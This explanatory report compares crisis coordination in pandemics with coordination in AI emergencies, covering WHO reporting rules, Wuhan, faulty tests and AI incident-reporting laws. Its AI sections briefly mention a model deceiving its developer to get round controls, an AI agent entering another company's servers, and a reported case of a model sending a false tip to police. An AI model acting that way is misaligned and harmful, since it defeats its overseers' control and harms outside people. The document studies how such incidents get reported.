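# Crisis coordination in pandemics and AI emergencies: institutions, information needs and failure modes

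## What crisis coordination is and what it requires

Crisis coordination means getting separate organisations to share what they know, agree on what to do and act together in an emergency. Governments divide their work among ministries, agencies and regions, and leave much of the rest to private companies. An epidemic or a large cyber attack cuts across these divisions. Frykmer and Becker (2024), in *Emergence and institutionalization of interorganizational coordination structures in crises*, describe this as a mismatch between the structure of organisations and the structure of problems.

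In February 2020, COVID-19 spread through a religious community in the South Korean city of Daegu, and the local authorities had too few hospital beds and medical staff. *Crisis Decision Making on a Global Scale* (Comfort, Kapucu and colleagues, 2020) describes how less affected local governments took in patients from Daegu, hundreds of doctors and nurses volunteered, and companies and hospitals offered buildings for people with mild symptoms. The Korean Center for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), the national public health agency, authorised test kits developed by private firms and could soon test more than 10,000 people a day. To retrace infected people's movements, the government combined data from 28 public and private organisations, including credit card and smartphone companies. None of these bodies could have contained the outbreak alone, because the beds, staff, test kits and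 location data were spread among them.

### Coordination capacity

Researchers define "coordination" differently. Comfort and colleagues use it to mean the degree to which organisations align their resources, tasks and time towards a shared goal. Gooding, Bertone and colleagues (2022), in *How can we strengthen partnership and coordination for health system emergency preparedness*, use it to mean the formal or informal arrangements through which groups collaborate. The difference matters because a government can have all the arrangements and very little alignment. For example, according to *Governing the Pandemic* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2021), the European Union had built systems for early warning and information sharing with a pandemic in mind, but its members did not use them when COVID-19 came.

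Coordination capacity is the standing ability of several organisations to share information, decide and act together in an emergency. It must exist beforehand because governments can do little to create it once an emergency begins. Boin and colleagues argue that a government in a crisis cannot quickly expand its capacity to govern without problems and side effects, though it can streamline the capacity it already has, usually by concentrating authority.

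Prevention lowers the chance that a virus starts to spread or that an AI system does damage, whereas coordination capacity affects what happens once prevention has failed. Having a skilled agency is not enough to create that capacity. Gooding and colleagues report that during droughts in Pakistan, the Food Department did its job of supplying wheat and rice, but it had too little contact with the Nutrition Department, and the ration bags sometimes lacked suitable food for some age groups.

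### What a coordinating body needs

A coordinating body is the organisation or committee that brings the others together in a crisis. To do that it needs the following:

- Timely information, which it turns into a situation picture: a shared, regularly updated account of what is happening, what is uncertain and what resources remain. This fails when reports arrive late or contradict one another. In Ethiopia, Gooding and colleagues found, regional staff did not always know whom to contact at national level, and the resulting tangle of channels spread misinformation.
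- A rule for declaring an emergency. Without a clear rule that someone has a duty to apply, officials spend the early days arguing over whether there is an emergency at all.
- A named leader with legal powers. Where nobody clearly leads, agencies issue competing orders: in Nepal, several national agencies sent parallel instructions to the same local governments.
- Working communications and enough staff. Both tend to give out under load, and failed communications systems are among the recurring problems that *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of disaster response in the United States, says responders can predict before an incident begins.
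- Money and supplies that it can commit. If others hold the budget, help comes late or goes elsewhere. Negotiation decides how Kenyan counties spend their emergency funds, the financial decision-makers take little part in technical discussions of drought, and health can go short.
- Links to other bodies, including ministries, regional governments, companies and foreign counterparts. Weak links leave gaps and duplicate work; in Ethiopia's COVID-19 response they contributed to late action by sectors other than health.
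- Enough trust that people obey. Where trust was low during COVID-19, Boin and colleagues write, citizens and businesses shirked the rules, the response worked less well, and trust fell further.

Much of this list matches what Gooding and colleagues found in eleven countries in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. They grouped their findings under inclusive membership, the structure and authority of the coordinating body, its capacity (staff, funding, communications) and political leadership. Their evidence is 26 reports that Oxford Policy Management, a consultancy, wrote or helped to write between 2019 and 2021. The reports are useful for seeing how coordination breaks down, since many are based on interviews and workshops with people involved. They are much weaker evidence of how much each item matters, because the countries differed in many ways at once. Stronger evidence is scarce. Gooding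 and colleagues cite an earlier review of coordination in humanitarian crises that found only four studies fit to include.

### The research behind the list

Boin and Bynander (2015) observe that almost every review of a large disaster names poor coordination as a cause of failure and recommends improving it, yet coordination still fails in most later crises. They argue that this happens because researchers lack a shared body of knowledge about coordination, so reviewers have no agreed standard for judging it. Their paper aims to restate what coordination is and to identify from existing research why it succeeds or fails.

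Without a shared standard for good coordination, people can judge the same response differently. *Organisational learning from the public health response to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports interviews about the work of Public Health England, then England's public health agency. Many participants called the agency's response well coordinated and credited its national response centre, while many others described duplicated effort and misunderstandings between teams. Both groups could be right, since they worked in different parts of the response. A more useful approach than a general verdict is to apply one of the definitions collected in *Enhancing response coordination through the assessment of response network structural dynamics*, which describes coordination as "managing the dependencies between activities". By that definition, a reviewer who blames poor coordination should be able to say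 which organisation needed something from another, what it needed, and when that failed to arrive.

Louise Comfort, a scholar of public administration, offers a way of locating the failure. Comfort (2007), in *Crisis Management in Hindsight*, used Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf coast in 2005, to argue that the standard model of emergency management collapses when it neglects what she calls cognition. She and her co-authors later applied her four functions to COVID-19:

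- Cognition is the capacity to recognise how large an emerging risk is and to act on that information.
- Communication is the process that gives sender and receiver the same understanding of a message. A bulletin that each hospital reads differently does not qualify.
- Coordination is the alignment of resources, tasks and time already described.
- Control is the capacity to respond to a threat while keeping the regular operations of society going. For COVID-19 that meant balancing the spread of infection, the build-up of healthcare and a safe level of economic and social activity. It has little to do with giving orders.

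Comfort treats cognition as the step that starts the others, and Comfort and colleagues emphasize it most in their comparison of three countries. South Korea had experienced an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. Its health agency stepped up surveillance for pneumonia on 3 January 2020 and began work on a test ten days later. In the United States, scientists and political leaders disagreed about how serious the threat was, and Comfort and colleagues blame this disagreement for delaying substantive federal action by more than two months. Faulty early tests made the problem worse because the low case count reassured officials. By 4 March the United States had run fewer than 2,000 tests, while South Korea, with about a sixth of the population, had run 140,000.

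Italy fits the scheme less well. Its government grasped the danger soon after doctors found a severely ill patient south of Milan on 19 February. But intensive care units had almost no spare beds, and leaders at different levels of government contradicted one another in public. Comfort and colleagues conclude that cognition is not enough without technical capacity and workable ways to communicate and coordinate.

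This comparison gives the framework only limited support. It covers three countries that differ in many ways besides cognition, and it was written up by the end of May 2020. The definition of cognition is also flawed because it includes acting on the risk, so a government that acts late will seem to have poor cognition whatever it knew. This makes Italy the most informative case, since it had the knowledge but lacked several other items on the list of needs.

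Comfort's account is also in tension with the demand for a named leader. The last decision point in Comfort's model is "self-organization and mobilization", in which a community assembles its own response. Many governments choose central command instead. Boin and colleagues found that centralisation during COVID-19 was seldom complete and did not last. It helped governments enforce heavy lockdowns, but in France formal centralisation made the response more rigid, which contributed to important failures. Australia, Canada and Germany, all federations, responded effectively at first. So a leader is useful but still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. Sweden's crisis secretariat sat directly under the prime minister, which gave its members formal authority. Larsson, Bynander and colleagues (2015) attribute its success to how they combined that authority with patient confidence-building.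 This evidence comes from the recollections of a small group of informants, so it should not carry much weight by itself.

Boin and colleagues attribute organisations' refusal to cooperate against a common threat mostly to incentives. Officials serve ministers who are accountable only for their own field, and agencies protect their territory and established ways of working. In the first weeks of COVID-19, departments in most governments worked together because public health clearly came first. As the economic and social harm grew, more departments pressed for influence and the consensus broke down. A coordinating body therefore has to expect cooperation to get harder as a crisis goes on.

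Boin and colleagues regard legitimacy as probably the most important asset a government can have when the response depends on how people behave. Yet Sweden's government had a good deal of it and did no better than governments that lacked it. Australia's government entered the pandemic with little public trust after handling a season of wildfires badly, but it suppressed the virus fairly well, which suggests that governments can earn trust during a crisis. The book dates from January 2021, covers twelve months and deals mainly with wealthy countries, and they expected to revise some of its findings.

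### The organisations involved

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has the widest view of a pandemic. It collects the disease reports that states must send it under the International Health Regulations, issues alerts and publishes guidance, but it cannot order governments to do anything. Comfort and colleagues write that decades of declining investment had left it without the staff, monitoring systems and networks it needed to respond early and effectively to COVID-19.

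Within a country, crisis coordination usually falls to the centre of government, the institutions that directly support a president or prime minister. The World Bank paper *Driving the COVID-19 response from the center* (Kunicova, 2020) gives the centre four functions in a pandemic: making the main decisions, overseeing the plans and budgets of the agencies that carry them out, collecting data on progress, and informing the public. Ministries and agencies run hospitals and close schools, and the centre has to settle conflicts between them, for instance when an education ministry wants to reopen schools and a health ministry objects. Where existing committees cannot cope, governments add temporary task forces. *Leading in a crisis* (Boin, 't Hart and Lindquist, 2020) calls these "adhocracies" and advises creating them sparingly and making their links to existing committees clear.

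In the United Kingdom the central crisis committee is COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms where ministers and officials meet. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives it scientific advice, but ministers make the decisions. In the United States the White House coordinates the federal response, and the Department of Health and Human Services and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supply much of the expertise. Regional authorities in both countries have their own powers, and American states used theirs very differently in 2020. California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, while eight states never issued one covering all residents.

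An AI incident, an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, involves different actors from a pandemic. Boin, McConnell and 't Hart class both pandemics and the threat of cyber breakdowns as transboundary crises, which cross national and institutional borders. That is a reason to expect the same needs in an AI incident, but the evidence for the list of needs comes from outbreaks and natural disasters, so extending it to AI relies on analogy.

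Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. They hold the models and many of the records of what the models did, and they can restrict a model or withdraw it. Cloud providers rent out the computers that many AI systems run on, and can cut off a customer. Government AI institutes study and test advanced models. The UK founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and the US Commerce Department set up a counterpart, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. These institutes offer technical knowledge to the rest of government, much as SAGE does. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warn other organisations of attacks and help them recover. Victims, such as a company whose servers an AI agent has entered, may have the earliest evidence that something is wrong.

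Private companies hold far more of the information and the means of response in an AI emergency than they do in an outbreak. The developer with the most complete records of an incident may also be the one whose system caused it, and it has to consider customers, investors and possible lawsuits before sharing those records.

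## Getting warnings and data to the people who decide

A warning about a new disease usually begins with a doctor who sees several patients with the same unexplained illness. The doctor tells the hospital, the hospital tells the local health authority, and regional and national agencies pass the report on until an official briefs a minister. Anyone along the way can delay the warning, tone it down or dismiss it before it reaches the minister.

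A bare warning is also too little to act on. A minister who has to choose between closing schools this week and waiting until next week needs to know:

- What is happening: which disease or fault it is, and where it has appeared.
- How fast it is growing, which sets how long the decision can wait.
- How severe it is. Early figures often mislead, because doctors find the sickest patients first and miss people with mild symptoms.
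- Who is exposed, for instance whether the disease has reached care homes or, for a software fault, which organisations run the affected system.
- What resources remain, such as free beds, test kits and rested staff.
- What is unknown. A low case count means little when hardly anyone has had a test, and somebody has to tell the minister so.

### What a delay costs

While an epidemic grows at a steady rate, the number of cases doubles in a fixed time. A delay therefore multiplies the number of cases by

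2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

During a 14-day delay, an outbreak grows to about 25 times its size if cases double every three days (4.7 doublings), and to about five times its size if they double every six days (2.3 doublings). Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so an otherwise sound plan can fail if it uses the wrong doubling time.

In March 2020, SAGE gave British ministers a mistaken estimate of how fast COVID-19 was spreading. On 16 March it estimated that UK cases might be doubling every five to six days. By 23 March, the day the government announced a lockdown, it put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days.

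| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold |
| 4 days | 3.4-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 25-fold |

If intensive care units could hold eight times as many COVID-19 patients as they had on a given day, they would fill after three doublings. That would take 15 to 18 days on the earlier estimate of the doubling time and 9 to 12 days on the later one, so the revision left about six days less to act.

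The formula is only a guide. Growth slows when people become cautious on their own, and intensive care numbers may not double at the same rate as infections. They also lag infections, since a patient who reaches intensive care typically caught the virus a couple of weeks earlier. The multiplier measures the effect of waiting only if the action would have stopped the growth.

### How states report to WHO

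The International Health Regulations (IHR) attach binding duties and deadlines to the chain of warning. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the current text. Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. A report then goes through these steps:

1. Local health workers report illness or death above the level expected for the time and place.
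2. National officials assess every urgent report within 48 hours.
3. They check whether the disease is one that states must always notify. The chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* includes polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza.
4. For other events, they answer the four questions of Annex 2. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?
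5. If at least two answers are yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
6. The state then keeps sending what it learns, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, the measures it has taken and the help it needs.

Two yes answers to the four main questions are a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that obliges someone to report. The bar is low because the main questions have eleven more detailed questions under them, and a yes to any one of these counts as a yes to its main question. For example, an illness with an unknown cause counts as unusual. If a foreign journalist then asks about it, that counts as a second yes, on the risk of travel or trade restrictions, and the state has to notify WHO. Under the rules, officials who know too little to answer the questions are still asked to keep WHO informed and to consult it.

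The 24-hour deadline is weak because it runs only from the assessment, so a warning can sit in a district office for three weeks without breaking any deadline at national level. National procedures can add another step. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the focal point seeks sign-off from the health department before it notifies WHO of a confirmed case of a listed disease, though it may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before laboratory confirmation.

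WHO may use unofficial reports, such as news stories, messages among doctors or information from another country, without waiting for a government to report an event. It must then ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to give a first reply and whatever information it has. If the state turns down an offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows.

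Until then, WHO mostly has to keep a state's own notification out of general circulation. It may release the information once it has declared an international emergency (covered in the next section) or confirmed international spread, or when control measures look likely to fail. Confidentiality makes states more willing to report early, but their neighbours may learn of the danger later.

### SARS and Wuhan

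These rules date from 2005 and were shaped heavily by severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The first known cases appeared in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. Provincial health officials investigated in January and circulated their findings in a secret document. Under Chinese law, information on such outbreaks was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. China reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003, after WHO had heard rumours through unofficial channels. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

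The concealment continued in Beijing. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that the city's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted. On 20 April officials raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339, and the health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts. China's silence that winter had broken no international reporting rule, because the regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2005 revision extended them to any event that may spread disease between countries, and its clause on unofficial reports meant that WHO no longer depended on governments to report outbreaks.

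In Wuhan both changes had some effect. In the last days of December 2019, doctors raised the alarm about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and on 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals an urgent notice, which leaked. The next day the commission published a statement about 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China found it. WHO asked for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, later than the 24 hours the rules allow. It alerted all member states on 5 January. With SARS, China's first report came nearly three months after the first known case.

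Police in Wuhan reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for warning colleagues in a private chat group about the virus that causes COVID-19. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence in the first days of January 2020, but it did not become public until 11 January. The official case count stayed at 41 for several days in the middle of the month, while the criteria for confirming a case relied heavily on a link to one seafood market. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus passed from person to person until 20 January.

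The outside world knew early that something was happening in Wuhan, but for almost three weeks it did not know how fast the outbreak was growing or who was exposed. The regulations require states to keep sending detailed information after the first notice. A missing first notice is easy to spot, but WHO has little means of proving that a state is withholding a laboratory result.

### Faulty tests and a full spreadsheet

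The flow of information to decision-makers can break down even when nobody conceals anything. In the United States, CDC began sending COVID-19 test kits to state laboratories on 5 February 2020, and within days several laboratories reported positive signals in samples that contained no virus. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes CDC's own investigation. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material. Synthetic genetic material from a CDC laboratory had contaminated the components for one of them. The components for another had a design flaw that made them react with each other, and 97% of plain water samples tested positive in the investigators' trials.

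The warning about the fault spread quickly, but laboratories had no substitute test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised no other test, and CDC told laboratories with repeated inconclusive results to send their specimens to CDC. Qualified laboratories could not use their own tests without prior FDA review until 29 February. The low case count that reassured American officials in those weeks reflected how little they knew about the spread of infection.

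Contamination set the United States back a month partly because its whole early picture of the epidemic depended on one product. *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports that European laboratories also received contaminated materials from commercial suppliers, which delayed testing in several countries. But Europe had many places to test, with 38 laboratories in 24 countries already able to do so by 29 January.

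In autumn 2020, Public Health England passed positive test results to contact tracers in an old Excel file format that holds 65,536 rows. When a file was full, the remaining cases dropped out, and 15,841 positive cases went missing between 25 September and 2 October. The people concerned got their own results, but tracers did not ask them whom they had met, and the official case count was too low. In the week before staff found the error, published cases averaged 4,853 a day. Once staff added the missing cases, the figure rose to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October.

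A shortened file looks like a complete one, which is probably why the error lasted a week. Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would have exposed it on the first day.

### What the spreadsheet error did

In *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, Fetzer and Graeber (2020) used the accident to estimate the harm done by late tracing. They compared successive versions of the official data to work out how many cases had reached the tracers late in each of 315 local areas. The number varied widely and was unrelated to an area's population or the earlier course of its epidemic. They then compared changes in infections and deaths between badly and lightly affected areas. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of late tracing if infections and deaths would otherwise have followed similar trends in all the areas.

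The error led to about 127,000 extra infections and 1,500 extra deaths by their most cautious estimate, and about 185,000 and 2,000 by their highest. The lower infection figure amounts to eight extra infections for every missing case. A later version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), estimated that proper tracing was associated with 63% fewer subsequent infections over six weeks than late tracing. The researchers checked the result in many ways, including with more than 50 characteristics of each area, but warned against taking the size of the effect at face value because infections cross local boundaries and grow non-linearly.

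Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, tracked individual cases and their contacts and found a much smaller effect. They compared 15,285 of the delayed cases with 43,742 unaffected cases from the same days. Tracing took six days from the test in the delayed group and three days in the other. The delay should have mattered most for the contacts of contacts. Among those who lived in a different household from the person who exposed them, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. Overall infection rates, hospital admissions and deaths did not clearly differ between the groups. Several of the researchers worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded the body that had made the error.

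The two results are hard to reconcile, and each method has limitations. Findlater and colleagues could count only contacts that people named, and they missed superspreading events, in which one person infects many. Their comparison group may also have suffered from the error, since a sudden backlog of old cases could slow down tracing for everyone in an area. Fetzer and Graeber found that tracing did get worse in the affected areas. However, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of research, concludes that stopping the spread requires tracers to isolate a patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts within two to three days of the first symptoms. Even in the unaffected group, tracers took three days from the test and reached only 58% of contacts. If the service was already too slow and incomplete to stop the spread, three more days would change less than the larger estimate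 implies.

A later review, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, rates the British evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive. The error may therefore have caused 1,500 deaths, but that figure is not established. Data transfers are worth checking whether or not the figure is right, because the check takes almost no time or money.

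### What AI developers must report

The law on AI incidents is newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, but notes that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. Legislation since 2024 varies in who receives reports, the deadlines and the definitions. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a stricter scheme for the United States. The table compares it with the existing rules, using "weights" to mean the numbers that make up a trained model.

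| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | What counts as an incident | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in danger | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, where this raises catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
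| New York, RAISE Act | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Close to California's definition | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
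| EU code of practice for the same models | As above | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above, with serious cyber breaches, including theft of weights | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | As in the general-purpose rule | Waits for rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
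| Ortega's proposal | A US government agency | Immediately, and within 24 hours | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case" | Proposal |

The EU's postponement of July 2026 covers high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or forms part of a regulated product. The separate reporting duty for those systems has little practical effect until the rules that classify them apply. The reporting duty still applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are the models most relevant to a large emergency. The statute does not specify how many days they have to report. The code of practice sets deadlines, but a developer can decline to sign it and show compliance in another way.

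Most of these definitions require serious harm. A model that entered another company's servers but harmed nobody would probably fall outside California's definition, unless it had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. A similar rule for outbreaks would let a country wait for deaths before reporting a new virus.

Ortega's definition of an incident would identify warnings sooner. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a national security case, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger. The developer might argue, for example, that the model cannot help a person without cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Evidence that such a person had done so with the model's help would count as an incident, even if the attack failed. Ortega defends the scheme by comparing it with US incident rules for nuclear power,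 aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that AI may come to threaten thousands of lives, as those fields do.

The drawback is that developers would write the claims they later have to report against, so vague claims would lead to few reported incidents. The proposal also covers only models released to the public, whereas several of the 2026 incidents described in a later section happened during training or testing.

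### Whether recipients can use the reports

According to the statute as printed by Counsel Stack, a developer's report to California's Office of Emergency Services must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These cover what happened and perhaps how severe it was, but the report can omit how fast the problem is growing, who is exposed and what remains unknown. The developer may file an amended report when it learns more, but this section of the law does not require it to. The health regulations, by contrast, require follow-up and list what it must contain.

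The office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other state agencies or the federal government. The section gives it no power to demand the model's records or to order the developer to contain the problem. Under Ortega's scheme, the agency receiving a report could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the model itself and require safety improvements afterwards, which would make the report far more useful. Besides these powers, the agency would need staff who understand the models.

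The 24-hour rule has a different fault, which is that it leaves the developer to choose an "appropriate" authority when lives are in danger, so the warning may go to a police force that has never dealt with an AI model. The health regulations avoid this by naming one contact point in each country. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive sensitive reports and pass them to agencies able to act, such as the Department of Homeland Security. In October 2026 the White House put a defence official in charge of designing a federal process, which would still need someone on duty at night to receive warnings.

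Fifteen days is reasonable for investigating an incident but much too long for responding to one. The doubling formula applies to an AI incident only if the source of the harm copies itself, as malicious software can. In other cases, an AI agent may do all its damage within hours, and a report two weeks later can only help prevent later incidents.

### Why reporters hold back

A state that announces an outbreak risks losing tourists and trade, and officials must predict that loss to answer the fourth question of Annex 2. Local officials may fear their superiors more than they fear WHO. AI developers have similar reasons to stay silent. CSET expects them to hesitate to report harm because it could damage their reputation, and to keep new capabilities from competitors. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) adds that a frank account of what engineers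 knew, and when, helps other developers avoid the same failure but also helps anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

Confidentiality reduces this fear. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in January 2027. But confidentiality keeps the information from outsiders who could use it, and from the public, who might judge the company.

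A second approach is to require less reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, argues in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that near misses belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early signs of trouble. Its members would do the reporting, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But others have reached a similar one. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and keep reports of near misses voluntary.

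Voluntary sharing has little track record. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The health regulations contain a possible middle course, a duty to consult WHO about events that officials do not yet understand. An AI developer could likewise be required to tell an agency about an unexplained event within a day, without having to declare it an incident or admit fault.

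These deadlines don't help if the developer hasn't noticed a problem. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't detect it until late September. Outsiders will often notice a problem first, as the Beijing surgeon did in 2003. California lets members of the public report incidents, but its emergency office doesn't have to review their reports. When WHO takes up an unofficial report of a possible international emergency, it has to ask the government concerned to respond.

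## Deciding when an event counts as an emergency

A declaration of emergency sends many organisations the same signal on the same day. A hospital that clears a ward or a ministry that buys protective equipment then knows that others are doing the same, so none has to act first. National declarations often release powers and money as well. When President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, he said the declaration would make as much as $50 billion available for the response.

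A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is the formal alert that WHO's Director-General can declare under the International Health Regulations. It comes with no dedicated fund, and the advice that follows it does not bind governments. Days after the May 2026 declaration over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, the Director-General announced another $3.4 million for the response, bringing the total to $3.9 million, according to allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures*. Six months later, WHO put the cost of the next six months at $1.576 billion, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000*.

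When WHO declares a PHEIC, it does tell each government what it wants done. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) asked the two affected countries to declare emergencies under their own laws, open an emergency operations centre under the head of state or another relevant authority, and report cases every day. It asked neighbouring countries to investigate any cluster of unexplained deaths within 24 hours, and all other countries to prepare for sick travellers but keep flights running.

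### How WHO declares an emergency

To count as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. A state's notification only starts the assessment. Normally the WHO Director-General then calls an Emergency Committee of outside experts, hears its advice and decides. The committee cannot declare an emergency itself, and the Director-General can overrule it. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over mpox although nine members of the committee opposed it and six were in favour.

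If the governments concerned agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it first and consult the committee afterwards about what to recommend. Tedros did this for the first time in May 2026, as he told reporters in a briefing published by WHO (2026). The DRC had announced the outbreak on 15 May, and he declared the PHEIC on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each criterion:

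- Extraordinary: laboratories had confirmed only eight cases, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. No approved vaccine or treatment existed for this type of Ebola.
- Risk to other countries: two travellers from the DRC, with no apparent link to each other, had tested positive in Kampala within 24 hours.
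- Need for coordination: the countries needed help to find out how far the virus had spread and to expand their response.

Most of this reasoning is about what officials did not know. Tedros treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, and the committee agreed two days later.

### A yes-or-no alarm

WHO can only declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) or not declare one, which makes the decision awkward for events in between. During an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC, WHO classified its response at the highest internal emergency level almost from the start. It declared a PHEIC only almost a year later, in July 2019, after the committee's fourth meeting, when the virus had reached Goma, a city of almost two million people. A WHO statement in allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* shows why the committee might hesitate. Its chair warned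 states not to use the declaration as an excuse for trade or travel restrictions, which would hurt the response and the people affected. Members were also disappointed by funding delays.

The amended regulations that took effect on 19 September 2025 add a second level, the "pandemic emergency". A PHEIC qualifies if it is caused by a communicable disease and meets four conditions:

1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
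2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "high risk" allow WHO to use the level before hospitals are full. In May 2026, Tedros found that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify.

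The new "pandemic emergency" level adds little to the effect of declaring a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). According to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, the amendments to the International Health Regulations give WHO no new powers, though they are meant to help countries share vaccines, treatments and tests. The new level is also above the PHEIC, whereas reviewers of earlier outbreaks had asked for one below it. A committee assessing a few hundred cases of an unfamiliar pneumonia therefore still has no lower level to declare if it decides against a PHEIC.

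### H1N1, Ebola and COVID-19

| Event | WHO informed or outbreak declared | PHEIC declared | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days |

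The intervals measure how long WHO took, and leave out the time that each virus had already spread unnoticed.

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States, and Mexico reported severe pneumonia in young adults. WHO Director-General Margaret Chan declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on the day the emergency committee met. On 11 June she announced a pandemic under a separate six-phase scale, which measured how widely a virus had spread but not how ill it made people. Most patients turned out to have mild disease. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated about six million people. In 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe accused WHO of causing unjustified fear and waste, and journalists reported that some WHO advisers had worked for vaccine and drug companies. In 2011 a review led by Harvey Fineberg,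 then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret and for having no usable measure of severity.

The charge of overreaction is weaker than it looked at the time. WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, but a 2012 study estimated that the virus killed roughly 284,000 people in its first year. The April decision also has to be judged on what Chan could have known then.

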